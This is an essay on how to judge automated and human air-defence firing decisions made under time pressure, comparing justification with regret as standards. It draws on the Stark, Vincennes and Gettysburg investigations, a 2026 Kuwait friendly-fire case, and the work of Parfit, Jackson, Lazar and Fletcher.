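# Justification and Regret as Standards for Automated Lethal Decisions Made Under Time Pressure

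## Firing on an unidentified aircraft, and two ways to judge it

Air defence crews try to stop aircraft, missiles and drones before they reach their targets. They work mostly from radar, and much of the work is now automated. In some modes, the system can launch an interceptor without a further order. Sometimes neither the crew nor the software can identify an approaching object, and there is only about a minute to act. The crew then has to decide whether to fire on what may be a missile, an airliner or a jet from their own side.

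Other people then have to judge the choice, either by asking whether the rules and evidence at the time permitted it, or by waiting for the facts and asking whether they now wish it had gone the other way. The answers often differ, and which one counts can affect whether an officer faces a court or whether an automated mode stays switched on. The problem is clearest in missile defence because there is so little time to decide. It also arises with decision-support systems, which propose, rank or describe targets but do not fire, though people using them usually have longer to check.

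### From radar echo to interception

The decision to fire was simple in the age of anti-aircraft guns. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) describes gunners who put up a "curtain of steel" against any threat and hardly coordinated with neighboring batteries. Guided missiles cost too much to use this way. Crews now had to choose the right unit to fire one missile, or at most two, at each target, while friendly fighters flew in the same airspace. Computers first helped by recommending which unit should take which target. Patriot, the ground-based missile system that the US Army fielded in the early 1980s, went further and put some of the decision logic into the weapon itself.

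Suppose such a battery guards a port, and something approaches over the sea. The first step is detection, in which the radar receives an echo and signal processing separates it from waves, birds and noise. People affect this step only by choosing beforehand which area the radar scans and how faint an echo the filter lets through. If the filter removes an object, it doesn't appear on anyone's screen.

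Software then joins successive echoes into a track, the system's running record of one detected object's position, speed, height and presumed identity. Operators watch the track and sometimes have to correct it, because the software can merge two aircraft into one track or swap the labels of two aircraft that cross paths.

The next two steps are classification, which determines what the object is, and identification, which determines whose it is. To classify the object, software compares its flight with stored profiles. A steep, very fast descent suggests a ballistic missile, while a level path at 900 kilometres an hour suggests a jet. The main tool for identification is identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile,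 since the transponder may be broken, switched off or set to the wrong code. Crews therefore also use any available flight plans, air corridors, radio warnings and reports from other units. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, a former US fighter pilot says that a pilot on an air defence mission should query the other aircraft first and, if that does not identify it as friendly, go and look at it, which a battery on the ground cannot do.

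The software ranks tracks by the danger they pose and calculates whether an interception is possible and until when. Someone then has to decide whether to fire, checking the track against the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when a force may fire, and considering information the software lacks, such as a telephone call about a late flight. In a Patriot battery, very few people do this. *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, 2019) describes a control station with a crew of three. An officer and an assistant work directly with the automated system, and the third member handles communications. A battalion centre coordinates several stations but has only a limited ability to act on any one of them remotely.

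Engagement is almost entirely automatic. The system computes an intercept point, then launches and guides the missile. In the final step, assessment, the radar shows whether the target has broken up or is still flying, and the crew decides whether to fire again. The radar cannot show whether the target was an enemy. That is usually established later, from the wreckage or the survivors.

### In, on and out of the loop

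Armed forces and their critics classify automated weapons by where the human stands in this sequence. With a human in the loop, the system waits for approval before it engages. With a human on the loop, it engages unless a supervisor stops it. With the human out of the loop, it engages and nobody can intervene. The engineer Thomas Sheridan made finer distinctions with a ten-step scale, which Hawley and colleagues adapt. At step five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. At step six, the operator has a limited time to veto it. From step seven on, the computer acts and only then informs the operator, if at all.

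These labels describe modes more than weapons, since one system can usually run in several. Aegis, the US Navy's radar and missile-control system for cruisers and destroyers, has settings that range from manual to automatic. In the semi-automatic settings, the computer prepares an engagement and an operator completes it. In the most automatic setting, the system launches at any track that fits criteria the crew entered beforehand. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, which waits for the operator, and an automatic one. According to Hawley and colleagues, American crews in both Gulf wars successfully used a "fully automatic, operator-monitored mode" against ballistic missiles, but misclassified tracks also led Patriot units to fire on friendly aircraft, especially in 2003.

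Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that defends a ship at very short range, is near the autonomous end of the range. Once its crew switches it to automatic, it searches, evaluates, tracks, fires and checks the result by itself. A person can still order it to stop, but an object moving at 250 metres a second covers the last two kilometres in eight seconds. Whether that person is on the loop or out of it therefore depends less on the switch than on how fast they can understand the display.

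An automatic mode also means that someone decides in advance, perhaps hours before, which tracks will qualify, and nobody makes a separate decision about this particular aircraft. This makes the crew's understanding of their equipment more important. When Drzymala and colleagues asked Patriot soldiers to rank eight problems by how much each could harm a mission, the soldiers put an incomplete understanding of how the system works first. Fifth was insufficient awareness of the current mode, in which the operator loses track of what the system is doing and will do next.

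### Four outcomes and sixty seconds

Whatever the mode, the choice comes down to firing or holding fire, and the object either is a threat or is not.

| | The object is a threat | The object is not a threat |
|---|---|---|
| **Fire** | The interceptor stops it, if the weapon works | False engagement: the crew attacks friends or civilians |
| **Hold fire** | Missed threat: the object reaches its target | The object passes unharmed |

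Firing on a harmless aircraft and holding fire against an attacker can both kill, and neither error can be corrected. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. A year earlier the frigate USS Stark had not fired on an Iraqi jet, whose missiles killed 37 of the ship's sailors. Holding fire is therefore not a safe default. A crew cannot avoid both errors through determination, because with the same sensors, a rule that permits firing on weaker evidence will let fewer threats through but hit more innocent aircraft.

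Better evidence would reduce both errors, but evidence takes time. Let the object close at 250 metres a second, roughly the cruising speed of an airliner, and let the crew first take notice of it at 20 kilometres. Let 5 kilometres be the last distance at which a launch is still useful. The time available is the distance between those two points divided by the speed:

(20,000 m − 5,000 m) ÷ 250 m/s = 60 seconds

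The last useful launch comes well before the object arrives because the interceptor needs time to reach it. If the interceptor averages 750 metres a second (an assumed figure), the two approach each other at 1,000 metres a second, and a launch when the object is 5 kilometres away leads to a meeting five seconds later, 3.75 kilometres out. A crew that wants the option of a second shot, and needs five seconds to see whether the first missile worked, must launch the first when the object is about 8.3 kilometres away, which cuts the 60 seconds to 47. With only one shot, an object moving at 500 metres a second would leave 30 seconds instead of 60, and one first detected at 10 kilometres, still moving at 250 metres a second, would leave 20. A slow drone at 50 metres a second would leave five minutes if the radar could detect it at 20 kilometres.

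The crew has less than the full minute to think, because a radio warning with a 20-second wait for an answer uses a third of it, and a second warning uses another third. Waiting still has value because firing generally cannot be undone, while a crew that holds fire can change its mind until the object reaches 5 kilometres.

### What each standard asks

Justification is a showing that an act was permissible under a stated standard. The standard at issue here consists of the rules that bound the crew and the evidence that they had, or could have obtained, in the time. Regret looks back from the outcome: now that the facts are in, do we wish that the crew had chosen otherwise? (Philosophers and decision theorists distinguish several kinds of regret, but the plain wish is enough to begin with.)

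In the earlier example, the sixty-second object does not answer the IFF query or two radio warnings, and it descends towards the port. The rules permit fire on an unresponsive aircraft that does this, and the crew launches at 6 kilometres. Divers then find a charter plane with a dead radio, and everyone wishes that the crew had held fire. If the divers had found a bomber instead, nobody would wish that. The crew saw the same screen and did the same thing in both versions, so a judge who applies the first standard must give the same verdict in both, while a judge who goes by regret must give opposite ones. Regret is just as awkward a standard when a crew fires without sending any query and happens to hit a bomber. No one wishes for a different result, although the crew broke the rules and will sooner or later hit something else.

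So far this favours justification, which also has the advantage that a crew can use it while deciding. With forty seconds gone, an officer can work out what the rules permit on the present evidence without knowing what the wreckage will show. But if the rules are bad, crews can follow them faithfully and kill the wrong people again and again, with a justification each time. There has to be some way to discover that the rules are bad, and a run of outcomes that everyone regrets is an obvious candidate. People can also dispute which evidence counts as available, and to whom.

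### Kuwait, March 2026

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, an Iranian drone hit an American command post at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait and killed six soldiers. Army investigators found that neither radar nor any other defence had detected it, according to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). Loudspeakers had announced an "all clear" about 20 minutes before the strike. Nobody decided to hold fire on the drone, because detection, the first step in the sequence, failed and there was no track to decide about.

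The investigators nevertheless concluded that "every effort was made" to prevent the deaths, which bereaved families and survivors rejected. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* recounts that soldiers had seen intelligence before the war that put the site on an Iranian target list, and that an Army major alleges leaders ignored warnings about its thin protection. These complaints are about what commanders knew beforehand, so the two sides disagree over what justification requires, more than over whether justification or regret is the right standard.

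Three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait at seven in the morning on 2 March, about 21 hours after the drone strike. The first official account, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), came from CENTCOM, the American military command for the Middle East. It attributed the loss to "Kuwaiti air defenses" during an attack by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected and survived, and Kuwait acknowledged the incident.

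Many people took "air defenses" to mean missiles on the ground. NDTV's *From Aircraft To Lives*, from the same day, lists Kuwait's ground-based systems, including Patriot, as the likely source. Then the Wall Street Journal, citing three people familiar with initial reports, blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) calls this "a completely different picture" from the first account. The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* reports that the fighter explanation fitted the damage to one of the jets, though the outlet could not confirm it independently. Unnamed sources also told Air & Space Forces Magazine that ground fire was no longer the leading theory. CENTCOM declined to comment on the Kuwaiti planes, and its original statement had not specified whether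 the fire came from the ground or the air.

Official sources have confirmed little more. The 5 October version of the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists three F-15Es lost to friendly fire over Kuwait but does not identify the shooter or the weapon. In late September, Valduga (2026) wrote in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that public information still did not fully explain the misidentification. The F/A-18 account is plausible but remains an allegation.

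We can apply the regret standard without the missing details, because everyone on the American and Kuwaiti side wishes that whoever fired had not. Judging whether the shooting was justified requires nearly all of those details. A battery crew would have had a radar track, an IFF result and perhaps a minute, while a fighter pilot might have been close enough to look. The former pilot in Air & Space Forces Magazine inferred from the six safe ejections that the shots came from behind, probably from heat-seeking missiles with small warheads. He argued that even a silent transponder does not justify an attack unless the aircraft shows hostile intent. If he is right, the shooting looks hard to justify. But he was describing how allied pilots train, and he did not know whether the F-15Es' transponders were on or what orders the Kuwaitis had that morning.

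The same gap is a reason for caution in using the case as evidence about machines. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* mentions the F/A-18 report but treats a Kuwaiti Patriot as the consensus explanation. If a pilot fired, an automated air defence system may have had no part in the shooting.

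## Three naval decisions and their official verdicts: Stark, Vincennes, Gettysburg

Little official information is available yet about the Kuwait shooting, but the US Navy has published much fuller investigations of three earlier cases in which a ship's crew had minutes to decide whether to fire on an approaching aircraft. The Stark held fire in 1987, the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner a year later, and the cruiser Gettysburg fired on two American jets in December 2024.

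In each case the reviewers tried to judge the captain by what he knew at the time. The idea is old. A week after the attack on the Stark, an opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times (1987) cited the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who thought a critic should take the commander's position and ignore everything the commander could not know, above all the outcome. This standard does not settle how much of a ship's information counts as the captain's knowledge. A warship's sensors may record something that a petty officer misreads and the captain never hears about, and the three sets of reviewers did not all treat such information the same way.

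### USS Stark, 17 May 1987

The Stark was patrolling the central Persian Gulf during the Iran–Iraq war. Iraqi jets often flew south to attack ships trading with Iran, and American crews tracked them. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp reconstructed the evening from testimony and radio recordings in an investigation that the U.S. Navy (2018) later released under freedom of information law.

At 20:15 the captain, Glenn Brindel, visited the combat information centre, the room from which a crew runs its radars and weapons. His officers told him that an Iraqi aircraft was heading south. He asked the tactical action officer, who was in charge of the room, to watch it closely, and at about 20:58 he went to his cabin. The ship's own radar picked up the jet at 21:01, but nobody told Brindel. A minute later a petty officer estimated that it would pass within four nautical miles (a nautical mile is 1.85 kilometres).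 At 21:03, with the jet 43 miles away, the petty officer asked permission to send it a standard radio warning. The tactical action officer told him to wait. At 21:05 the jet turned towards the ship from about 32 miles, and for roughly two minutes nobody in the room noticed.

The aircraft was an Iraqi Mirage with two Exocet anti-ship missiles, which have a range of about 38 miles. It launched the first at about 21:07, around the time the tactical action officer saw the turn and sent for the captain, and the second a minute later. The Iraqi pilot also seems to have made a mistake. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported in June that he felt sure his target was inside the zone Iran had closed to foreign ships, where Iraq treated any vessel as hostile. American tracking data put the Stark at least 10 miles outside it.

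The Stark's crew never made a deliberate decision not to shoot, so "held fire" is a generous description of what they did. The two warnings they sent at 21:08 departed from the required wording, and the first missile was already in the air. One fire-control technician had left the room on personal business, the weapons control officer's seat was empty, and the ship's Phalanx gun stayed on stand-by throughout. The crew fired nothing and launched no decoys. The two missiles hit within about 30 seconds of each other, and 37 sailors died. The first missile did not explode, but it carried burning propellant deep into the sailors' sleeping quarters, and investigators judged it the more damaging of the two.

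Sharp faulted the command, concluding that the combat system, "if properly employed", could have defended the ship before it was hit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. His investigators charged Brindel with "laxness". The rules had left the captain free to defend the ship. His orders stated, "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack," and staff officers had told the crew that a deliberate attack was unlikely but an indiscriminate one was a significant danger.

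Brindel conceded some failings in the watch but blamed the equipment. He wrote in a letter, described in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Skipper Blames Faulty Radar*, that the ship's radars and electronics "did not function as advertised". Sharp's findings partly support him, since the radar's automatic tracking was out of order and the Phalanx had an intermittent fault. But the crew had the jet on radar for eight minutes and a petty officer wanted to warn it, so faulty equipment cannot explain why they stayed silent.

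A better defence is that the crew had little reason to expect an Iraqi attack. Iraq had flown about 330 such missions in nine months and struck 40 ships, none of them an American warship, and it was "practically an ally", as an article from the U.S. Naval Institute points out. The article accepts that Brindel had authority to encourage earlier action, but distinguishes having that authority from being expected to use it. On that record, a crew that fired on every Iraqi jet that came close would have killed friendly pilots. A radio warning at 43 miles, however, would have done almost no harm. The Stark's crew may well have been right not to shoot at 21:05 but wrong not to prepare for an attack.

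The punishment fell between those two judgements. Admiral Frank Kelso reprimanded Brindel and the tactical action officer, Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, and both left the Navy, but neither faced a court-martial. *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*, in the Los Angeles Times, lists among Kelso's reasons the unexpected source of the attack and the two officers' part in saving the ship afterwards.

### USS Vincennes, 3 July 1988

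After the attack on the Stark, American commanders in the Gulf received revised rules, which stressed that they did not have to wait to be shot at. The Vincennes arrived the following May. Its orders contained the same sentence about not absorbing a first attack. Intelligence officers had also told the crew that Iran had moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airfield, and that Iran might try something around the Fourth of July.

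On the morning of 3 July, the *Vincennes* was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas 27 minutes late. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's recollections, which diverge from the tapes within about three minutes of take-off.

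| Local time | What the sensors recorded | What the crew reported or did |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | New track over the runway at 47 miles, 900 feet | Logged it as "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 10:20 | 34 miles, about 6,200 feet, climbing, with only the code that the control tower had assigned | Reported an F-14 replying with a military code |
| 10:21 | 28 miles, still climbing | Told the task force commander that they would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away |
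| 10:22 | 20 miles, climbing through 10,000 feet | Captain held fire |
| 10:23–10:24 | About 15 miles and closing, climbing past 12,000 feet | Reported it descending and speeding up |
| 10:24:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | Two missiles struck it |

The F-14 report came from an IFF error. Airliners and military aircraft both use transponder Mode III, but Mode II is military, and the manufacturer had never fitted it to an Airbus. Flight 655 transmitted the Mode III code 6760 from take-off until the missiles hit. But the operator who queried it got a Mode II reply, code 1100, which American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The reply appeared once or perhaps twice, and the ship's main computer never recorded it. The operator was using a separate device that picks up replies only from a chosen distance, and he had to adjust that distance by hand as the target moved. He set it on Bandar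 Abbas. If he left it there as the airliner flew away, the device would have kept picking up replies from the airfield, and the weather that day was carrying radio signals unusually far. Fogarty's superiors thought it plausible that a military aircraft on the ground had replied.

The aircraft remained labeled an F-14. One officer suggested that it might be commercial, but nobody else questioned the report. The crew had airline timetables in the room, and the same operator had checked his when the track first appeared. The timetable had the flight leaving at 09:50, and the time was then 10:17.

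The report of a descent is harder to explain. When the aircraft was between 15 and 12 miles away, a petty officer began calling out that it was descending, although his console would have shown it climbing. Three others on watch supported him, perhaps only because they had heard him. A medical team attributed the mistake to stress and to "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who expects an attack rejects data that do not fit. Captain Will Rogers's chief adviser on air defence passed the reports on without checking the display in front of him. Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats, and the large screens he used could not show altitude.

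The unanswered warnings were weaker evidence of hostile intent than they seem. The investigators' summary lists five on the military distress frequency and four on the civilian one, while the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* reports 12 in total. The Navy's own briefing for arriving ships said that commercial aircraft would not answer on the military frequency. On the civilian frequency, the pilots would have heard a call to an "unknown aircraft" on a given course and speed, and the investigators found that such calls did not make clear whom the ship was addressing. The crew also pointed a fire-control radar at the aircraft, which would alert a fighter pilot, but airliners do not normally carry the receiver that detects it. An attacker and an airliner would both have stayed silent in response to the military calls and the radar, so that silence was very little help in telling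 which of them was approaching.

Rogers had permission to fire at 20 miles but let the aircraft come closer, because the ship had detected none of the radar emissions he would expect from an F-14. At 383 knots, an aircraft covers the next ten miles in about 94 seconds. While he waited, he received no better evidence, only false reports that the aircraft was descending. He turned the firing key at 10:24:05, and all 290 people aboard the airliner died.

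Fogarty's report went through two senior officers to the Secretary of Defense. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, agreed that Rogers had made the correct decision with the facts and time he had. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, went further and concluded that, given what Rogers believed, there was "no other prudent or responsible course". Crowe held Iran principally responsible because it had started the gunfight and let an airliner fly into it. Secretary Frank Carlucci approved the findings.

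Crist had also given one officer, whose name the Pentagon blacked out, a letter of censure. Crowe wanted it withdrawn, in part because such letters are supposed to be private and the publicity had made that impossible. He also thought the officer's conduct was not culpable. Carlucci ordered the letter withdrawn, and nobody aboard the Vincennes was disciplined. The U.S. Department of Defense published his order with the report.

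Crist and Crowe disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Crist thought the report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that it was decisive, and argued that each mistake alone probably did not change the outcome. Even without the F-14 label, he wrote, the aircraft would have remained an assumed hostile, and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way.

This clears the captain but puts some of the blame on the rules. If Crowe was right, a crew that read every instrument correctly would still have shot down a delayed airliner climbing normally inside its air corridor, because it came from Iran during a skirmish and did not answer the radio. The standing instruction to log every track from Iran as an assumed enemy would then be a major cause of the shootdown. Crist evidently saw this problem, because he ordered a correction to that instruction. If Crowe was wrong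 and the errors did matter, the crew could have corrected the most important one, since their consoles showed the true altitude.

The case is also weaker evidence about machines than people sometimes claim. Crowe found that the Aegis system had worked as designed and that its data were accurate, but nobody can know whether the software would have spared the airliner, because even in automatic mode the same crew would have set its criteria under the same orders.

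Critics of the verdict have focused on what the ship was doing there, and Fogarty's own chronology supports much of their case. The Vincennes went north that morning to investigate gunboats that were questioning merchant ships, none of which had asked for help. At 09:45 its helicopter, which was watching the boats, reported that they had fired on it, with bursts about 100 yards away. The cruiser then headed for the boats at high speed. When it asked permission to fire, the task force commander first wanted confirmation that the boats were not leaving, and the ship answered that they were approaching. It opened fire at 10:13 and, during the fight, entered Iranian territorial waters, which its rules allowed only in pursuit of a force that still posed an imminent threat.

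In Fogarty's account, the boats had shot first and two had turned towards the American ships, which may well have justified firing on the boats. It is less clear that a cruiser needed to chase them, and the chase helped create the pressure that Crowe later cited in Rogers's favour. Whether someone can appeal to an emergency he helped create is a separate question from whether he read his evidence properly.

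Rogers later maintained that his decisions were correct. The United States apologised and in 1988 offered compensation, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The United States and Iran reached a settlement in 1996.

### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

The Gettysburg was escorting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Hours earlier, the carrier's strike group had made its first attacks on the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, and then spent hours defending itself against drones and anti-ship missiles. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* describes airspace crowded with American aircraft returning to the carrier while other tracks needed attention.

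The crew had trouble telling them apart. Link 16, the data network that ships and aircraft use to share the positions and identities of their tracks, kept dropping out. When it did, the cruiser had to identify aircraft from its own sensors, but IFF was degraded, and both the cruiser's main radar and the group's radar plane had limitations that night.

Accounts of the investigation differ on how much equipment was to blame. Marine Corps Times (2025) lists failed equipment and a long pattern of rushed training among the causes. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that no mechanical failures contributed. Both can be true if "mechanical" excludes an intermittent data link. But the second account makes it harder for the captain to blame his equipment, as Brindel tried to do.

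The aircraft were two F/A-18F Super Hornets from the Truman. The Gettysburg fired a missile at each shortly before midnight Greenwich time on 21 December (22 December in the Red Sea). The first crew ejected just before the missile hit their jet, and rescuers pulled both aviators from the water. The second missile missed by about 100 feet, according to The Aviationist, while The Washington Times (2025) reports that it deactivated before impact. Janes quotes the Navy as saying there were no casualties or major injuries.

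After the first launch, someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us," and word of possible friendly fire spread through the command channels while the cruiser could still have fired again. The Navy has a code word for this situation, "Bittersweet", but Marine Corps Times recounts that commanders saw the disaster coming too late for it to help. Almost five minutes reportedly passed without a cease-fire order. By then the people under fire were telling the Navy who they were, so this failure is different from misidentifying a jet.

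The Navy published its 152-page investigation in December 2025. Investigators found that the Gettysburg captain's decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent" given the information he had, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025). They wrote that he had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. The Washington Times adds that the crew should have known from "multiple data points" that the aircraft were friendly.

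The investigators did not blame only the captain; Task & Purpose reports that people at several levels could have prevented the shooting. The Navy cited a lack of joint training between the cruiser and the rest of the strike group, of cohesion across the group, and of "forceful backup" on the ship, meaning subordinates who will press the point when they think the captain is wrong. The investigators drew particular attention to the 45 days before the incident. The Gettysburg had reportedly spent only seven of them operating with the strike group, which gave its crew less chance to learn what the carrier's aircraft looked like on the cruiser's displays during a normal return to the ship.

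The captain left the ship after a standard two-year tour, and the Navy's partly redacted report does not show whether he was removed for cause. The Navy said only that it had taken "appropriate accountability actions", in a release quoted in The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

### Why the deadliest decision drew the mildest verdict

If the reviewers had simply punished bad results, the Vincennes would have fared worst and the Gettysburg best. The order was almost the reverse.

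| Ship | What its own equipment showed | Deaths | Official view of the captain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stark | A jet turning towards the ship | 37 | Lax; reprimanded |
| Vincennes | A climbing aircraft with no military code in the main system | 290 | Acted reasonably |
| Gettysburg | Several signs that the jets were friendly | 0 | Neither reasonable nor prudent |

So outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result, cannot alone explain the verdicts. The wording of the reviewers' test doesn't explain them either, since the Vincennes and Gettysburg reviewers both asked whether the decision was reasonable and prudent given the information the captain had.

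Crowe and the Gettysburg's investigators seem to have applied different standards. Crowe judged Rogers by what Rogers believed, which philosophers call a belief-relative standard. The captain of the Gettysburg presumably believed that he was under attack, so he might have been cleared on that test too. His investigators applied a stricter, evidence-relative standard and held him to what he should have understood from the evidence around him. Crowe also thought it reasonable, even necessary, for Rogers to rely on his team, because nobody can double-check every report in a battle. On the Gettysburg, the team's failure to correct the captain became part of the case against the ship. Backup was also weak on the other two ships. On the Vincennes, a suggestion that the aircraft was commercial did not change the decision, and on the Stark, the petty officer who wanted to send a warning was told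 to wait and did.

One explanation is that the facts differed. Rogers was in a gunfight, and the approaching aircraft had come from an airfield that Iranian fighters used. The Gettysburg had also been defending against attacks, but its targets were returning aircraft from its own carrier. Standards may also have risen, since by 2024 the Navy had had 36 years to learn that a crew should check a report against the console.

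The less flattering explanation is that military institutions judge harm to their own people more severely. The Stark's command failed American sailors and the Gettysburg endangered American aviators, and the Navy faulted both captains. The Vincennes killed foreigners, most of them Iranian, and the Pentagon cleared its captain and held Iran mainly responsible. The Pentagon also had a practical reason to be lenient, since finding fault would have strengthened any legal claim against the United States.

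Some evidence counts against this. Fogarty's investigators published data that embarrassed the Navy, including the altitude the crew had misread, and Crist tried to censure an officer. An institution concerned only with protecting itself would probably have done neither. But Carlucci withdrew the censure, and the difference in facts does not explain why Crowe so readily excused a senior adviser for failing to look at the screen in front of him. These three cases do not prove bias, because the nationality of the victims and the strength of the captain's excuse would each predict the same verdicts. An American inquiry that cleared a crew for killing Americans on evidence as poor as Rogers had, or condemned one for killing foreigners, would help to separate the two explanations.

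## When a mistaken killing can be justified

Admiral Crowe judged the captain of the Vincennes by what he believed, while the Gettysburg's investigators judged its captain by what he should have understood. The philosopher Derek Parfit named this difference in *On What Matters* (2011), and *not knowing everything that matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, gives his definitions. An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong, in the ordinary sense, for someone who knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the belief-relative sense if it would be wrong supposing the agent's beliefs about those facts were true. It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense if it would be wrong supposing the truth of the beliefs that the available evidence gives the agent decisive reasons to hold. An act is permissible in any of these senses when it is not wrong in that sense.

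The crew in the earlier example, who shot down a charter plane with a dead radio, acted wrongly in the fact-relative sense. If they sincerely believed the plane was a bomber, they did nothing wrong in the belief-relative sense. The evidence-relative verdict depends on how strongly a silent transponder, two unanswered warnings and a descent towards the port supported that belief. Parfit wanted to keep all the senses, because without them "we and others may needlessly disagree". A passenger's widow who calls the shooting wrong and an admiral who calls it right may agree about everything that happened but be judging it in different senses.

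The crew, however, needed a standard they could use after forty seconds had passed. "Fire only if it really is hostile" is useless to people who cannot tell whether it is. The belief-relative standard is too easy to follow. A crew that sincerely believes the aircraft is hostile meets it whether or not they read the altitude display, so it gives them no reason to check the display before firing. The standard also cannot be applied in a fully automatic mode, because nobody holds any belief about the particular aircraft.

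That leaves the evidence-relative standard, which gives an officer a reason to look at the evidence and a conclusion he can reach in the time he has. He may still misread it, and people in the same room can have different evidence, as they did on the Vincennes. But he can try to follow the standard, and a reviewer can later compare what he did with what the instruments showed. For an automatic mode, the reviewer can compare the system's data with the criteria the crew entered.

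### The doctor and the three drugs

The crew should not simply do whatever is most likely to be right on the facts, as Jackson's best-known example shows. In *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, Jackson (1991) argued that people should act on what is likely to turn out well, given the limits of their knowledge. In his example, a doctor has three drugs to choose from for a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but the doctor cannot tell which is which.

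She should obviously prescribe drug A, even though she knows that either B or C is the best treatment on the facts. If she tried to maximise her chance of doing what is best on the facts, she would pick B or C and kill about half of such patients.

The same structure arises in air defence. Suppose a frigate in a busy strait detects an aircraft, and the evidence is evenly balanced between an attacker and an airliner with 200 people aboard. The crew can fire at once, carry on as before, or send a warning, turn the ship so that its short-range gun covers the aircraft's approach, and ready decoys. The third option would stop most attacks but not all, and a hard turn in crowded water carries some risk of a collision. The figures below are invented and exclude any attackers' deaths.

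| | Expected deaths if it is an attacker | Expected deaths if it is an airliner | Expected deaths at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fire at once** | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| **Carry on** | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| **Warn and manoeuvre** | 10 | 1 | 5.5 |

Warning the aircraft and manoeuvring is clearly the right choice on the evidence, and with these figures it would remain so over a wide range of odds. It is never the best choice given what the aircraft actually is, because firing is better if it is an attacker and carrying on is better if it is an airliner. The Stark's petty officer proposed an option of this kind when he asked to send a radio warning at 43 miles, and it would have been a good idea even if the Iraqi jet had flown harmlessly past.

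In the sixty-second case, however, the crew eventually runs out of middle options and has to fire or give up the chance. Either choice might then be the best one on the facts, and Jackson's case no longer gives an obvious answer. It is more useful for judging how a crew spent the time before then.

Jackson was a consequentialist, meaning that he judged acts by their results. His lesson may also apply to deontologists, who hold that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, can be wrong even when they produce better results. In *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar says that deontologists have been slow to address risk because ordinary decision theory looks so much like consequentialism, but he argues that the theory's basic tenets should not put them off. He begins with a gardener whose plant has yellowing leaves, a symptom of both too much water and too little. Doing nothing kills the plant, and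 acting on the wrong diagnosis kills it faster. Silence on the radio can likewise have causes that call for opposite responses.

A deontologist still has to decide how to account for unknown facts. Lazar, in *Deontological Decision Theory and the Grounds of Subjective Permissibility*, distinguishes two approaches. One starts from verdicts about which acts are objectively permissible and tries to satisfy them as well as possible under uncertainty. The other starts from the objective moral reasons themselves. The three-drug example suggests why the choice matters. If only the best treatment counted as permissible, a doctor who just maximised her chance of acting permissibly would gamble on B or C. She can avoid this by also considering how serious each possible wrong would be. If she starts from reasons, she already weighs the very strong reason against killing her patient by how likely the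 drug is to kill.

### Justified, or only excused

One could object that the charter plane's passengers did nothing to forfeit their right not to be killed. It seems odd that evidence on a stranger's radar screen could take that right away. People who share this view tend to say that a crew that makes a reasonable mistake has an excuse for the killing but no justification.

The distinction between justification and excuse comes from criminal law. Fletcher's *Justification* explains it with three questions. Did the act violate a norm of the criminal law? If so, was the violation unlawful or justified? If it was unlawful, is this person accountable for it? Killing a fly violates no norm. Killing an aggressor in self-defence violates the norm against homicide but is justified. An insane attacker has no justification, but his condition excuses him. Someone who claims a justification is saying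 that the act was right, while someone who claims an excuse concedes that it was wrong but denies responsibility for it.

Fletcher thinks that a person who kills an innocent stranger in mistaken self-defence has only an excuse, even if the mistake was reasonable, because justification requires a real attack. He acknowledges that American legislation and the common law treat mistaken and actual self-defence alike, whereas West German law separated them. He thinks justification also requires the defender to know about the attack. A patient who hits his doctor out of anger about the bill, unaware that the doctor is about to murder him with an injection of air, has no justification.

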